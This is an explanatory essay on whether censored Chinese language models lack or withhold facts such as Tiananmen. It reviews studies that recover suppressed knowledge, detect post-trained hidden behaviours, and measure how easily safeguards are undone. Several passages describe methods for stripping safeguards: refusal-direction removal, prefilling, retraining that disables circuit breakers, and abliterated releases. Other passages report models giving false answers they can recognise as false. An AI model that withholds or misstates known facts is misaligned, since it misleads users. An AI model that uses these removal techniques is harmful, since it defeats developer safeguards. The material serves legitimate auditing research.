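According to the summary of CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, published in October 2026, Alibaba's Qwen "has no memory of Tiananmen Square", which implies missing knowledge. The article's opening instead called the model "programmed for censorship", which implies withheld knowledge, and reported new research in which Qwen didn't acknowledge the violent suppression of Hong Kong's protests in 2019. That finding describes Qwen's answers and doesn't establish whether the model lacked the knowledge or withheld it.

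Other tests of Chinese models have the same limit. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, two companies' tests of Qwen in October only counted kinds of output and didn't examine training data and post-training separately. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) tested DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen in *Controlling information in the age of AI*. Its head of investigations called such models "fed by propaganda" and designed to prevent people from getting around censorship. That may be true, but it combines two causes, training data and deliberate design, that a test of answers can't separate.

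### Why the two look alike

A model may leave the Dorvik shooting out of its history of the port because it doesn't know about the shooting or because post-training taught it not to mention it, and the text can be the same either way. The model may also know about the shooting and just not have mentioned it this time.

An outsider can at least detect refusals by searching for their typical wording and see which subjects trigger them. But a refusal shows only that a subject is restricted, not whether the model knows about it, since even Rathi and Radford's models without medical knowledge learned to refuse health questions.

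A filtered corpus leaves no such mark. The remaining text doesn't record what someone deleted, so the model has no reason to report a gap. Filtering can also just change the model's emphasis. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, expect a model trained on the text censors left to be less likely to reflect prohibited views. Only a reader who already knows about the shooting can notice that it is missing.

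A missing answer can also come from separate filters in a company's chat service. Slides from the Censored Planet Lab show an error from the Chinese chatbot Kimi that mentions a content filter and displays the message "Let's talk about a different topic". Their example of blocked output shows Baidu's chatbot partway through an account of the Cultural Revolution, so the model behind that service could clearly write about the subject. The research project SpeechMap got many errors from Alibaba's commercial Qwen-Max in 2025 and interpreted them as an extra layer of censorship outside the model.

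Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), who study how Chinese services comply with censorship rules, consider it effectively impossible to keep all objectionable text out of a training corpus. If they are right, a large Chinese model has probably learned something about any famous censored event. If it doesn't discuss one, the cause is more likely to be later training or the service than missing data.

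### Recovering facts from censored models

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. Earlier researchers had mostly studied models they had trained to keep secrets, and such artificial secrets may be unusually easy to find. Casademunt and colleagues instead studied Chinese open-weight models, which nobody had built for this purpose. The main tests used Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller model that also processes images.

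GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests, Hong Kong and the treatment of Uyghurs. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and the researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers. They used 10 of these to tune their techniques and the other 90 for the test.

They also needed a list of facts that a truthful answer might contain. They collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model of similar ability, and split them into single facts. They kept a fact only if it appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, confirmed it. This left more than 1,500 facts. For a question about how people in China remember the 1989 protests, for example, the list included candles and the image of the man in front of the tanks.

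The first evidence that the Qwen models had learned these facts was that their answers sometimes included them. The researchers asked each question ten times and counted a fact as stated if more answers gave it correctly than contradicted it. By this measure, Qwen3-32B stated 69% of the facts when asked ordinary questions, though many of its individual answers contained falsehoods. The smaller model stated only 26%.

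The researchers then tried to recover the rest in several ways:

- They changed the prompt, either by telling the model to be truthful or by first showing it 16 of its own accurate answers to unrelated questions.
- They changed what the model had to continue. In one version they wrote the first words of its reply, and in another they presented the whole task as plain text without the usual chat formatting.
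- They changed the model's internal activity, by removing the direction associated with refusal or by steering the model towards truthfulness.
- They fine-tuned the model on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China.

The table shows the percentage of facts that each model stated or contradicted over ten answers. The remaining facts either never came up or were contradicted as often as they were stated.

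| Technique | Qwen3-32B: stated | Qwen3-32B: contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: stated | Qwen3-VL-8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 68.8 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
| Instruction to be truthful | 76.1 | 19.6 | 26.9 | 42.0 |
| 16 example answers | 85.9 | 8.3 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
| First words of the reply supplied | 77.4 | 14.7 | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| Plain text without chat formatting | 85.1 | 7.5 | 60.9 | 22.1 |
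| Refusal direction removed | 85.7 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 38.0 |
| Steering towards truthfulness | 84.9 | 9.9 | 39.5 | 37.0 |
| Fine-tuning on honesty | 77.3 | 16.6 | 73.2 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 97.8 | 0.8 | 97.8 | 0.8 |

No single technique was best for both models. Fine-tuning almost tripled the share of facts that the smaller model stated but helped the larger one much less. One technique, having the models continue a message from the user instead of a reply, led both to state fewer facts than they did when asked ordinary questions.

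None of the techniques gave the models information about the censored subjects, so the recovered facts must have come from the models' own parameters. Casademunt and colleagues also considered whether facts could have leaked in through training examples written by Western models. This is unlikely, because examples that the censored models had written themselves generally worked better.

The plain-text version framed the first answer as the official Chinese one and asked for an unbiased alternative, so a model could also respond by writing something more critical of China, whether or not it knew the facts. But general hostility wouldn't produce a specific symbol or name, and the larger model produced about as many facts with the example answers, which contained no such hint.

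Several techniques seem to have worked by disrupting censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Answers became more accurate even when the examples in the prompt were random conversations, and fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and replies also helped. This fits the view that post-training adds only a thin layer over the pretrained model.

The two simplest techniques also worked on much larger models. DeepSeek-R1 stated 26% of the facts over ten ordinary answers and 92% after 16 examples. The plain-text version raised the share from 41% to 92% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 40% to 81% for Qwen3.5-397B. These averages cover all 12 subjects, with no separate figure for Tiananmen Square, but Qwen's increase would be hard to explain if the model had no memory of such events.

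### Whether a model recognizes its own false answers

A model that can't be made to state a fact may still recognize a false statement about it. Casademunt and colleagues showed the Qwen models their own earlier answers, presented as another model's work, and asked whether they were accurate. They measured the result as

balanced accuracy = (share of false answers flagged + share of true answers accepted) / 2

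which gives 50% for guessing. Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of the false answers and accepted 91.7% of the true ones, for a score of 86.3%. GPT-4.1 mini scored 91.8% on the same answers. The smaller Qwen model scored 83.2%, but it also flagged 29% of the true answers.

Asking a model whether its own last answer contained inaccuracies worked less well. Qwen3-32B's score fell to 75.3%. The smaller model scored 34.4%, worse than guessing, because it reported inaccuracies more often after true answers than after false ones. Simple classifiers of the models' internal activity, trained on statements unrelated to China, scored 71.3% for the larger model and 82.7% for the smaller one.

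These scores suggest that the models had information that contradicted their answers. The scores may overstate how well the method would work in an audit, because the researchers left out answers that were only partly true. A model could also flag an answer for sounding like an official statement, without having the information to identify the wrong fact.

### What stayed hidden

No technique recovered all the facts. Even with the best one, Qwen3-32B's answers contradicted 8% of the facts and never included another 6%. The smaller model's answers contradicted 20% and never included 7%. Casademunt and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can interpret, but most of the patterns they found reflected only the words in the prompt.

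Post-training may hide the still-missing facts especially well, or the models may never have learned them. A smaller model usually learns fewer facts, which may explain part of its lower score. When a model contradicts a fact, the cause is just as unclear, since the model could have learned the official version from state media during pretraining.

The choice of questions also limits the result. GPT-5.2 was asked for the best-known aspects of each subject, and such famous facts are the most likely to survive in a censored corpus. The experiment is therefore good evidence about Tiananmen Square but weak evidence about a local shooting like the one in Dorvik. The selection also favoured questions that drew false answers over questions that the models always refused. Casademunt and colleagues expect removing the refusal direction to work best on the questions that were always refused.

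### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Recovering a fact from a model shows that the model learned it, but not when its developer trained the model to withhold it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), which matched Qwen2.5's base version to its chat version, offers a way to find out what post-training changed, even if the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

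Comparing the internal activity of a base model and its chat version isn't enough, because post-training changes that activity a little on almost every prompt. The researchers therefore first trained a copy of the base model to imitate the chat version on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training minimized

average over prompts of Σ ‖h(copy) − h(chat)‖², summed over the layers of the model

where h is the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model begins its reply. The copy learns the general effects of post-training this way. If post-training also taught the chat version something special about a rare subject, the ordinary prompts give the copy little chance to learn it, and the two models should still differ on that subject.

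To find such subjects, the researchers compared the models on 518 groups of ten new prompts. In Qwen2.5, the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first. Its average mismatch was 4.4 standard deviations above the mean when measured by distance and 3.6 when measured by angle. By angle, the mismatch was only about 1.8 times the average, calculated from the published mean and standard deviation. But a group chosen in advance would rank first by chance only once in 518 times.

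The result for DeepSeek was much weaker. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the same group scored 1.8 by distance and 0.9 by angle. The first score is just inside the top 5%, where one group in 20 would land by chance, and the second is below that level. The researchers call the censorship results modest compared with those for hidden behaviours that they or others had deliberately trained into models.

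In the Llama 2 control, the group on China scored below average, so the method doesn't automatically single out Chinese politics.

### Whether this locates the censorship in post-training

In one appendix, the researchers express "high confidence" that the behaviour in Qwen was deliberately post-trained. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they write that comparing a base model with its chat version can't distinguish intentional censorship from any other effect of post-training. The second statement is better supported, because post-training could have changed how Qwen processes these prompts for several reasons, and a score taken before the reply begins doesn't show what the model will write.

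For Qwen, the comparison points to post-training, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from pretraining. The two versions share the same pretraining, so the comparison largely cancels out any effects of a censored corpus. If a developer censored only the corpus, the method should find no difference between the versions.

The DeepSeek result doesn't support even the narrower conclusion. The only DeepSeek model the paper names is a base model, which by definition has had no post-training. Unless the researchers tested a chat version, any mismatch must have another cause, such as a difference in training data between the two models they compared.

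Questioning the base model gives better evidence. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights*, an individual's analysis of Qwen3.5-9B, found that the base version answers accurately about Tiananmen Square and similar subjects. It also traced the chat version's political censorship to a small mechanism that can be switched off. These findings and the facts that Casademunt and colleagues recovered from other Qwen models show that post-training has taught Qwen to withhold knowledge it has about Tiananmen, so "no memory" is a poor description of its silence.

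### Testing one disputed fact

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model ever learned that forty people died in Dorvik. The model describes a quiet month with a regatta. The auditor could work through these tests in order, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Ask a downloaded copy, many times and in several languages.** If the copy gives the death toll but the company's chatbot refuses, the service was blocking it. If the copy gives the toll only occasionally, it knows the fact and usually withholds it. Less common languages are worth including, since SpeechMap found Qwen3's censorship less consistent in Finnish than in Chinese.

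2. **Ask about two comparison events.** One is a ferry accident in Dorvik that received about as much press coverage as the shooting, and the other is a shooting that the auditor has invented. A model that knows nothing about the ferry either has probably read little about the town. If it knows about the ferry but not the shooting, someone may have singled out the shooting, but this could have happened in the corpus or in post-training. If it confidently gives a death toll for the invented event, it is guessing, and a later answer of "forty" would mean little.

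3. **Test recognition.** The auditor offers five plausible options for each of four details, such as the date, the death toll, the pier and the regiment. A model that guesses would get all four right once in 5⁴ = 625 attempts. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence that the model has the information, while a score near chance is inconclusive because the model may have learned to choose the official version.

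4. **Change the setting without supplying the fact.** The techniques from the Qwen experiments belong here. If the correct details emerge, the model was withholding them. If a refusal merely gives way to another story about the regatta, the auditor has removed the refusal and learned nothing about the shooting.

5. **Ask the base model, if the developer has published it.** A correct answer shows that the model learned the fact in pretraining and that later training suppressed it. If only the chat version can produce the fact, it probably came from post-training data. If neither can, a gap becomes more likely, though a base model often needs many attempts because it continues text instead of answering questions.

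6. **Search the corpus, if it is public.** Finding no account of the shooting is the strongest evidence of missing knowledge. Finding one shows only that the model could have learned about it, since models don't remember everything they read.

An answer that isn't a refusal can easily mislead the auditor at the fourth step. In Interpretic AI's modified version of Qwen3.8-27B, only 4% of answers to sensitive questions still counted as censored. But the company's test didn't measure accuracy, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports the company's warning that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct.

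### Why a failed search proves less

The first five tests can prove that a model knows a fact, if the auditor didn't supply it and the model couldn't easily have guessed it. But they can't prove that the model never learned the fact, because a better technique might still recover it.

How much a failure should count depends on how good the tests are. Let p be the auditor's initial probability that the model is withholding the fact, with missing knowledge as the only alternative, and let r be the share of withheld facts that the tests recover. If the tests find nothing, the probability becomes

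P(withheld | nothing found) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

With p = 0.5 and r = 0.6, the result is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. The auditor has reason to suspect a gap but is far from certain. A success is much more conclusive. If tests recover withheld facts 60% of the time and the model names all four details correctly, the probability that it was only guessing is less than 1%.

The value of 0.6 roughly matches the Qwen results. Of the facts that ordinary questions didn't bring out, the best technique recovered a net 55% from the larger model and 64% from the smaller one. The true rate for withheld facts could be higher, because some of the unrecovered facts may have been missing from the start. But these were famous events, and the rate could be much lower for obscure events or for a model with more thorough post-training. At r = 0.2, a failed search reduces the probability of withholding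 only from 50% to 44%.

Trying more techniques adds only limited evidence, because they may all fail to elicit a fact for the same reason. Only the sixth test checks directly for missing knowledge, and it requires the training corpus, which most developers keep private. Without that corpus, an auditor can prove that a model is withholding a fact but can at best show that it probably never learned one.

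## How hard each kind of restriction is to undo

Further training on ordinary questions and answers might be enough to stop a model from withholding a fact it knows, but a model that never learned the fact needs to be given the missing text.

One can therefore measure how reversible a restriction is by what it costs to remove, in text, computing and expertise. When the developer wants to prevent the removal, researchers call this cost tamper resistance. They usually report it as an amount of further training, which is easier to judge as a share of the original training:

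relative cost = tokens of further training needed / tokens of pretraining

The answer depends on when a restriction counts as undone. A model may stop refusing long before it answers correctly.

### A filter for dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering training data could protect an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. Their filter first searched each document for terms such as "pathogen", using a list generated by another language model. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further review and stayed in the corpus. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then selected which of the rest to delete. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

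The strictest version deleted every document that the word list caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final part. A milder version used the classifier only in the final part, where it kept almost half of the documents that the word list had caught.

The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For the models trained on filtered data, they repeated some of the remaining text to reach the same total as the model trained on unfiltered data.

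O'Brien and colleagues tested the effect of filtering with multiple-choice questions about harmless biology that stands in for knowledge useful in making weapons. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, the model never saw the options side by side, and the researchers checked which answer it assigned the highest probability. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that version, but they matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

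The main comparison was between filtering and circuit breaking, a post-training method that goes further than teaching a model to decline: it scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes a chosen subject. Before any retraining, the two methods suppressed the biology about equally well.

O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards withstood. They then repeated the retraining with Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology. Circuit breaking, one of the post-training safeguards, soon stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change.

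The harmless text couldn't have taught either kind of model the biology, so the model with circuit breaking must still have had the knowledge, and the extra training made it accessible again. A company could therefore accidentally remove a post-training safeguard just by fine-tuning a model on the company's own documents.

### Where the filter failed

Filtering didn't stop the models from using biology supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breaking did not, which is a reason to combine the two methods. No defence, alone or in combination, worked when the models were both retrained and given the text.

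How much this matters depends on where the text comes from. If a search tool can find a dangerous paper, a person usually can too, and O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model then adds little. Their argument is weaker if the person needs help to understand the paper.

The models' resistance to retraining is also modest in absolute terms. Three hundred million tokens is about 1/1,800 of their pretraining data, and the longest test took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps of retraining could run thousands more for little extra money. They also warn that a different method might have recovered more, so their tests can't establish how well the models would resist the best possible attempt.

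O'Brien and colleagues expect text to be a larger obstacle than computing. They suggest that a good retraining set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Producing the biology questions and accompanying documents for this and related benchmarks cost over $200,000. Tice and colleagues spent only about $35,000 to train a model of this size from scratch on the same amount of text, so for a small model, the missing text could cost as much as the model. The computing for a large commercial model would cost far more, but a person who downloads the model gets the benefit of that computing for free.

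### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Knowledge filtered out of the training data is harder to restore if the model is also trained to get worse at medical text during pretraining, as in Glarou and Jaggi's DETER method. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each of their models needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The unlearned models, which were trained with DETER, had gone through document filtering first.

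| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token removal | Filtering, then unlearning | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage grows with model size, whereas unlearning after pretraining never adds much to filtering. It is too early to rely on this trend because Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression and more token removal for the largest models, and they pretrained each model only once.

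Even 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining tokens. Every method failed within the tests. O'Brien and colleagues' filter seems thousands of times stronger than the document filter in the table, but the two studies used different criteria for recovery. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens needed for the model to predict medical papers normally, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer questions.

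Glarou and Jaggi also tracked how well the models predicted correct answers to medical questions, and DETER's lead over token removal didn't last on this measure. After about 16 million tokens, the DETER model still did worse than the document-filtered one, as intended, but only about as badly as the model with token removal. DETER's advantage may therefore come partly from making a model slower to relearn medical writing, rather than from leaving it with less medical knowledge.

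DETER also makes labeling mistakes more harmful. If a classifier wrongly labels a document as medical, a filter removes it from the training data, but DETER may also train the model against it. Glarou and Jaggi tested only medicine. A filter can easily confuse an exile's report with a government press release, so in political text the same error could make a model worse at representing a view that nobody meant to suppress.

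### Versions of DeepSeek and Qwen without the censorship

Political restrictions in Chinese models have mostly been easy to remove. In June 2024, Willison (2024) reported one tester's finding that some unofficial fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2 showed little or no sign of these restrictions.

The American search company Perplexity made a larger attempt in 2025 with R1 1776, a modified version of DeepSeek's R1. It identified about 300 censored subjects and, according to Naseh and colleagues, retrained the model on 40,000 prompts in several languages. eWeek reports that when researchers asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original R1 made no forecast and repeated China's claim to Taiwan. The modified version gave a financial analysis that included the risk of China retaliating with export bans or cyberattacks.

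Perplexity's download page for the model, *R1 1776*, describes a test on more than 1,000 examples, judged by both people and language models. It reports that the model reasons as well as the original. But the restored answers are poor evidence of what R1 already knew, because the retraining may have taught the model some facts as well as uncovering others. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity found it difficult to collect accurate answers to the censored prompts and hasn't disclosed where it got them.

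An independent test of R1 1776 found refusals that Perplexity's own test had missed. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined a 70-billion-parameter version of the model, both at full precision and in a compressed form that stored each parameter in 8 bits to save memory. The compressed model refused to discuss ten groups of subjects, most of them sensitive in China, while the full-precision model refused none of them. Perplexity had tested the full-precision model but was running the compressed one in its own service. It fixed the problem in April 2025.

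Compressing Perplexity's retrained model only rounded its parameters, so compression can't have taught it to refuse questions about Tiananmen Square. The old refusals must have survived the retraining in some form. Training a model to stop refusing can evidently suppress its refusals without erasing them, just as refusal training may suppress what a model knows without erasing it.

More modified models appeared in 2026, several from companies that had something to gain and measured their own models. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* covers two from October. Interpretic AI edited the parameters of Qwen3.8-27B directly, and Hirundo, which evaluates and repairs models for other organisations, retrained a Qwen coding model. In November, Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) presented a version of Qwen3.8-27B that the company had trained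 "to reinforce Western values". Razzaq (2026), writing for the news site MarkTechPost, reports that the training text was 52.8 million tokens.

| Company | What it counted | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI | Censored answers to 113 sensitive questions | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Hirundo | Answers with censorship, bias or propaganda, out of 500 questions | 46.6% | 4.0% |
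| Nous Research | Answers that adopted the Chinese state's account, out of 803 questions | 22% | 0.9% |

Interpretic and Nous started from the same model, but one found four times as much censorship in it as the other. Interpretic asked in Chinese about sensitive politics, while Nous took its prompts from English-language sources on broader subjects, such as education and the environment. The percentages therefore reflect the differences between the tests more than which company did the better job. *Measurements of censorship* reported finding no outside replication of the two October results as of 1 November, but Nous has published its questions and scoring instructions, so others can check its figures.

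Nous was the only one of the three to report a score for facts. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average rose from 2.32 to 2.98. An answer that denied even one required fact scored 0, so the model could improve a lot just by no longer contradicting the facts. If every answer that stopped following the official line had risen from 0 to the new average, that would have added about 0.63 points, nearly the whole gain. The true contribution is smaller, because some of those answers had stated the facts while endorsing the official account. Still, the retraining may have added little knowledge. The original score also wasn't unusually low for a model of this size, since Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 2.58 with almost no propaganda.

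Other vendors give accounts that fit this. Hartford's *ReAligned Qwen3.5 2B* presents the ReAligned models as releasing facts that Chinese models already contain but post-training suppresses. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) reports removing political restrictions while keeping those on harmful subjects, which would mean the two can be separated. These are sales claims, but researchers without a product to sell have also recovered suppressed facts from Qwen models.

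### Restored answers and old associations

A model that no longer refuses to discuss a subject may still describe it as the censor would like. Ko (2026) tested this in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the American company Nvidia. Volunteers had published "abliterated" versions of both models, from which they had removed the internal signal associated with refusal without adding any training text.

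Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, wrote or adapted pairs of statements, such as one that fits the position of Taiwan's government and one that fits Beijing's. The score for each pair is

d = P(yes | Taiwan's side) − P(yes | Beijing's side)

where P is the probability that the model agrees with the statement. A score of +1 means that it always takes Taiwan's side, and −1 that it always takes Beijing's. Ko asked about each pair in English and in both kinds of Chinese characters, the traditional ones used in Taiwan and the simplified ones used on the mainland.

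Removing refusals from Qwen raised its scores by 0.21 to 0.34, and the model no longer refused any question about 1989. But it still agreed, in all three scripts, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, and it still used the Chinese authorities' names for the events of 1989 as if they were its own. Taiwan's status is disputed, so agreeing with Beijing isn't a factual error like denying that soldiers fired on protesters, but it does show that a model can keep a position after its refusals are removed.

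Nemotron's answers depended much more on the script. It agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic with a probability of 0.91 when the sentence was in simplified characters and 0.06 when the same sentence was in traditional ones. Removing the refusal signal changed its scores by at most 0.06. On similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, the script made no difference.

The likely source is the pretraining text. Ko found that, in 740,000 Chinese web documents, passages about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often in simplified characters as in traditional characters. If the model learned different associations from each script, there is no reason to expect removing refusals to change them. Ko can't rule out post-training, though, because Nvidia's post-training data included text generated by Chinese models. In Qwen, the remaining position could also come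 from training on approved answers, which needn't involve the refusal signal.

Ko tested heavily compressed copies, with most parameters stored in about 2 bits each. Since compression brought censorship back in R1 1776, Beijing's position might be less firmly fixed in full-precision copies.

Hirundo's results suggest that retraining can undo more than abliteration can. Before retraining, 70% of the web applications that its Qwen model wrote for a US defence contractor were open to attack, compared with 59% of those for a Chinese one. Afterwards, this gap and two others were no longer statistically significant, although a different comparison still showed a gap. But Hirundo had chosen the task that showed the clearest gap in a small trial, and writing less secure code for one client isn't the same as having a political association.

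"Restoring" is also a misleading word for associations, because a model that learned from a censored corpus has no earlier, uncensored set to restore. A missing fact, by contrast, has a correct version to put back. Nous Research chose "Western values" as the replacement and acknowledges that it hasn't remedied every behaviour associated with the old viewpoint. Another company could use the same procedure to install different associations.

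### Whether values resist retraining as biology does

The biology result probably doesn't extend to values. O'Brien and colleagues retrained some of the models that Maini and colleagues had pretrained on text filtered to remove harmful content. The filtered models didn't consistently resist the retraining better than unfiltered ones. This fits the suggestion that the effects of filtering last when it removes precise knowledge, but not when it aims to change how a model tends to behave.

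Experiments on choices and opinions support the same conclusion. In the test with the fictional shipping charter, 164 examples were enough to reverse most of a model's decisions, and an even mixture of example replies removed a learned preference for one American party's views. Both took far fewer than 300 million tokens. But the tendencies in both experiments had been learned in a short period of training. Reward models keep biases from pretraining, which suggests that values absorbed over trillions of tokens may be harder to shift. Nobody appears to have pretrained a model without one political viewpoint and then measured how much text it takes to restore it.

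Historical facts are closer to the biology case, but a single event such as the Dorvik shooting takes far less text to restore than a whole field like dangerous biology. A few dozen newspaper reports would come to perhaps 30,000 tokens, and even many rewritten copies would be a tiny amount of training text. The difficulty is finding the reports. Biology papers still exist after a developer leaves them out of a corpus, but if a state deletes every account of a shooting, there may be nothing left to train on.

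### What a developer, a downloader and a user can change

The cost also depends on who is paying it. The table sets out what each party can realistically do.

| | Refusals and approved answers | Missing facts | Associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Change the post-training, or switch off separate filters | Return the text to the corpus and train again | Change the balance of the corpus or the post-training |
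| Person with a copy of an open-weight model | Fine-tune or edit the model, or download someone else's modified version | Fine-tune on the missing text, after finding it | Fine-tune towards another viewpoint, with uncertain depth |
| User of a chat service | Rephrase the question or give instructions | Paste the missing text into the prompt | Give instructions that override the model's position |

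A user's changes last only for one conversation, but they can have a large effect. When Ko gave the abliterated Qwen model a four-sentence instruction, its scores rose to between +0.93 and +0.97 in all three scripts. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used the biology in the prompt without retraining. But a user who doesn't know about the Dorvik shooting has no reason to paste in a report about it. On a commercial service, a separate filter may also block the question before it reaches the model.

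Once one person with a copy of a model removes a restriction and publishes the modified version, everyone else can download it. Perplexity's page recorded about 57,000 downloads of one such model, R1 1776, in a month. People could share a model retrained on dangerous biology in the same way. A developer can't call back copies that people have already downloaded, so a safeguard holds only if no one who is willing to remove it has the skill and resources to do so.

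A developer who keeps the model private has more options. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could filter a dangerous subject out of the training data, then let the model consult a database of the removed material when it serves trusted users. The filter's main weakness is that models can still work with text they are given, and here that would give a vaccine researcher access that other users don't have.

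A restriction that is hard to undo is useful when it removes instructions for making a virus more dangerous, but harmful when it removes a record of what soldiers did in Dorvik. One filter can have both effects. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter deleted many documents that their own classifier would have kept, and any harmless biology the models missed as a result would be as hard to restore as the dangerous kind.

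## Auditing the values a model has absorbed

An auditor with a record of the Dorvik shooting can check the death toll a model gives, but no record shows how the model ought to judge the soldiers. If it calls them reckless in one answer and dutiful in another, neither answer is the correct one that training has hidden. Casademunt and colleagues could recover withheld facts from Qwen because they had a list of true statements to score its answers against, and nobody can write such a list for values.

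Auditors often have no uncensored version of the model to compare with. The base model shows how the model responded before post-training, but it learned from the same corpus. Another developer's model learned from a different corpus, which may have its own slant. Auditors therefore have to combine evidence from the training text, the model's answers and its internal activity.

### The political lean of a corpus

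*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* examined three families of models with public training text: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The researchers chose these families because their training text barely overlaps. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six sets of training text and had two language models classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

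Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, recorded which documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. The stance of a corpus on each issue is

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. A score of 1 means that they all support it.

To measure the models' own stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting advice tools, for example that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They put each statement to a model 2,160 times, varying the wording and the instructions. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the model's stances on the eight issues and those of its training text.

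| Training text | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Left-leaning per right-leaning | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3, example replies | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
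| Olmo 3, ranked pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 | 0.93 |

About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral. Olmo 3's post-training text contained even less politics, but its political content was more one-sided. The imbalance may be larger than the table shows, because the sorting method missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones in a test on American news.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is based on only eight issues, and the one for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, isn't statistically significant. The stances in the four pretraining corpora are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon would probably match Olmo's corpus about as well as its own. The results fit the idea that models absorb a lean common to most English web text, but they can't show that a model got its stances from its own corpus in particular.

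A stance score also can't distinguish removal from flooding. In the Dorvik example, either deleting massacre passages or adding riot passages would raise the stance in the government's favour from 0.2 to 0.71. To tell the two apart, an auditor would need to know how many passages of each kind the data originally contained.

### The same request in two Chinese scripts

Most commercial developers don't publish their corpora, so outsiders have to study the models' answers. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested seven Western models, including GPT-4o, two versions of Claude and two of Gemini. They asked each model to "tell me about" 1,147 subjects, including 582 keywords censored in China and 500 political prisoners. They wrote every request in both the simplified characters of mainland China and the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong. The words and grammar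 were the same, so any difference in the answers had to come from the script or from chance. They repeated each request ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

When asked about the Uyghurs in simplified Chinese characters, ChatGPT described festivals and farming, then mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. When asked in traditional characters, it described camps, forced assimilation and genocide.

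The models had plenty of censored text to learn from. In *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs*, Ahmed and Knockel (2024) searched Common Crawl for 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules and found pages from all but one.

To compare thousands of answers, Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize text that resembles censored writing. Its censored examples were 587,819 articles from Baidu Baike, and its uncensored examples came from Chinese Wikipedia. It classified 99.98% of new encyclopedia articles correctly. It classified 91% of news articles correctly, labelling 93% of those from Chinese state media as censored and 87% of those from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored.

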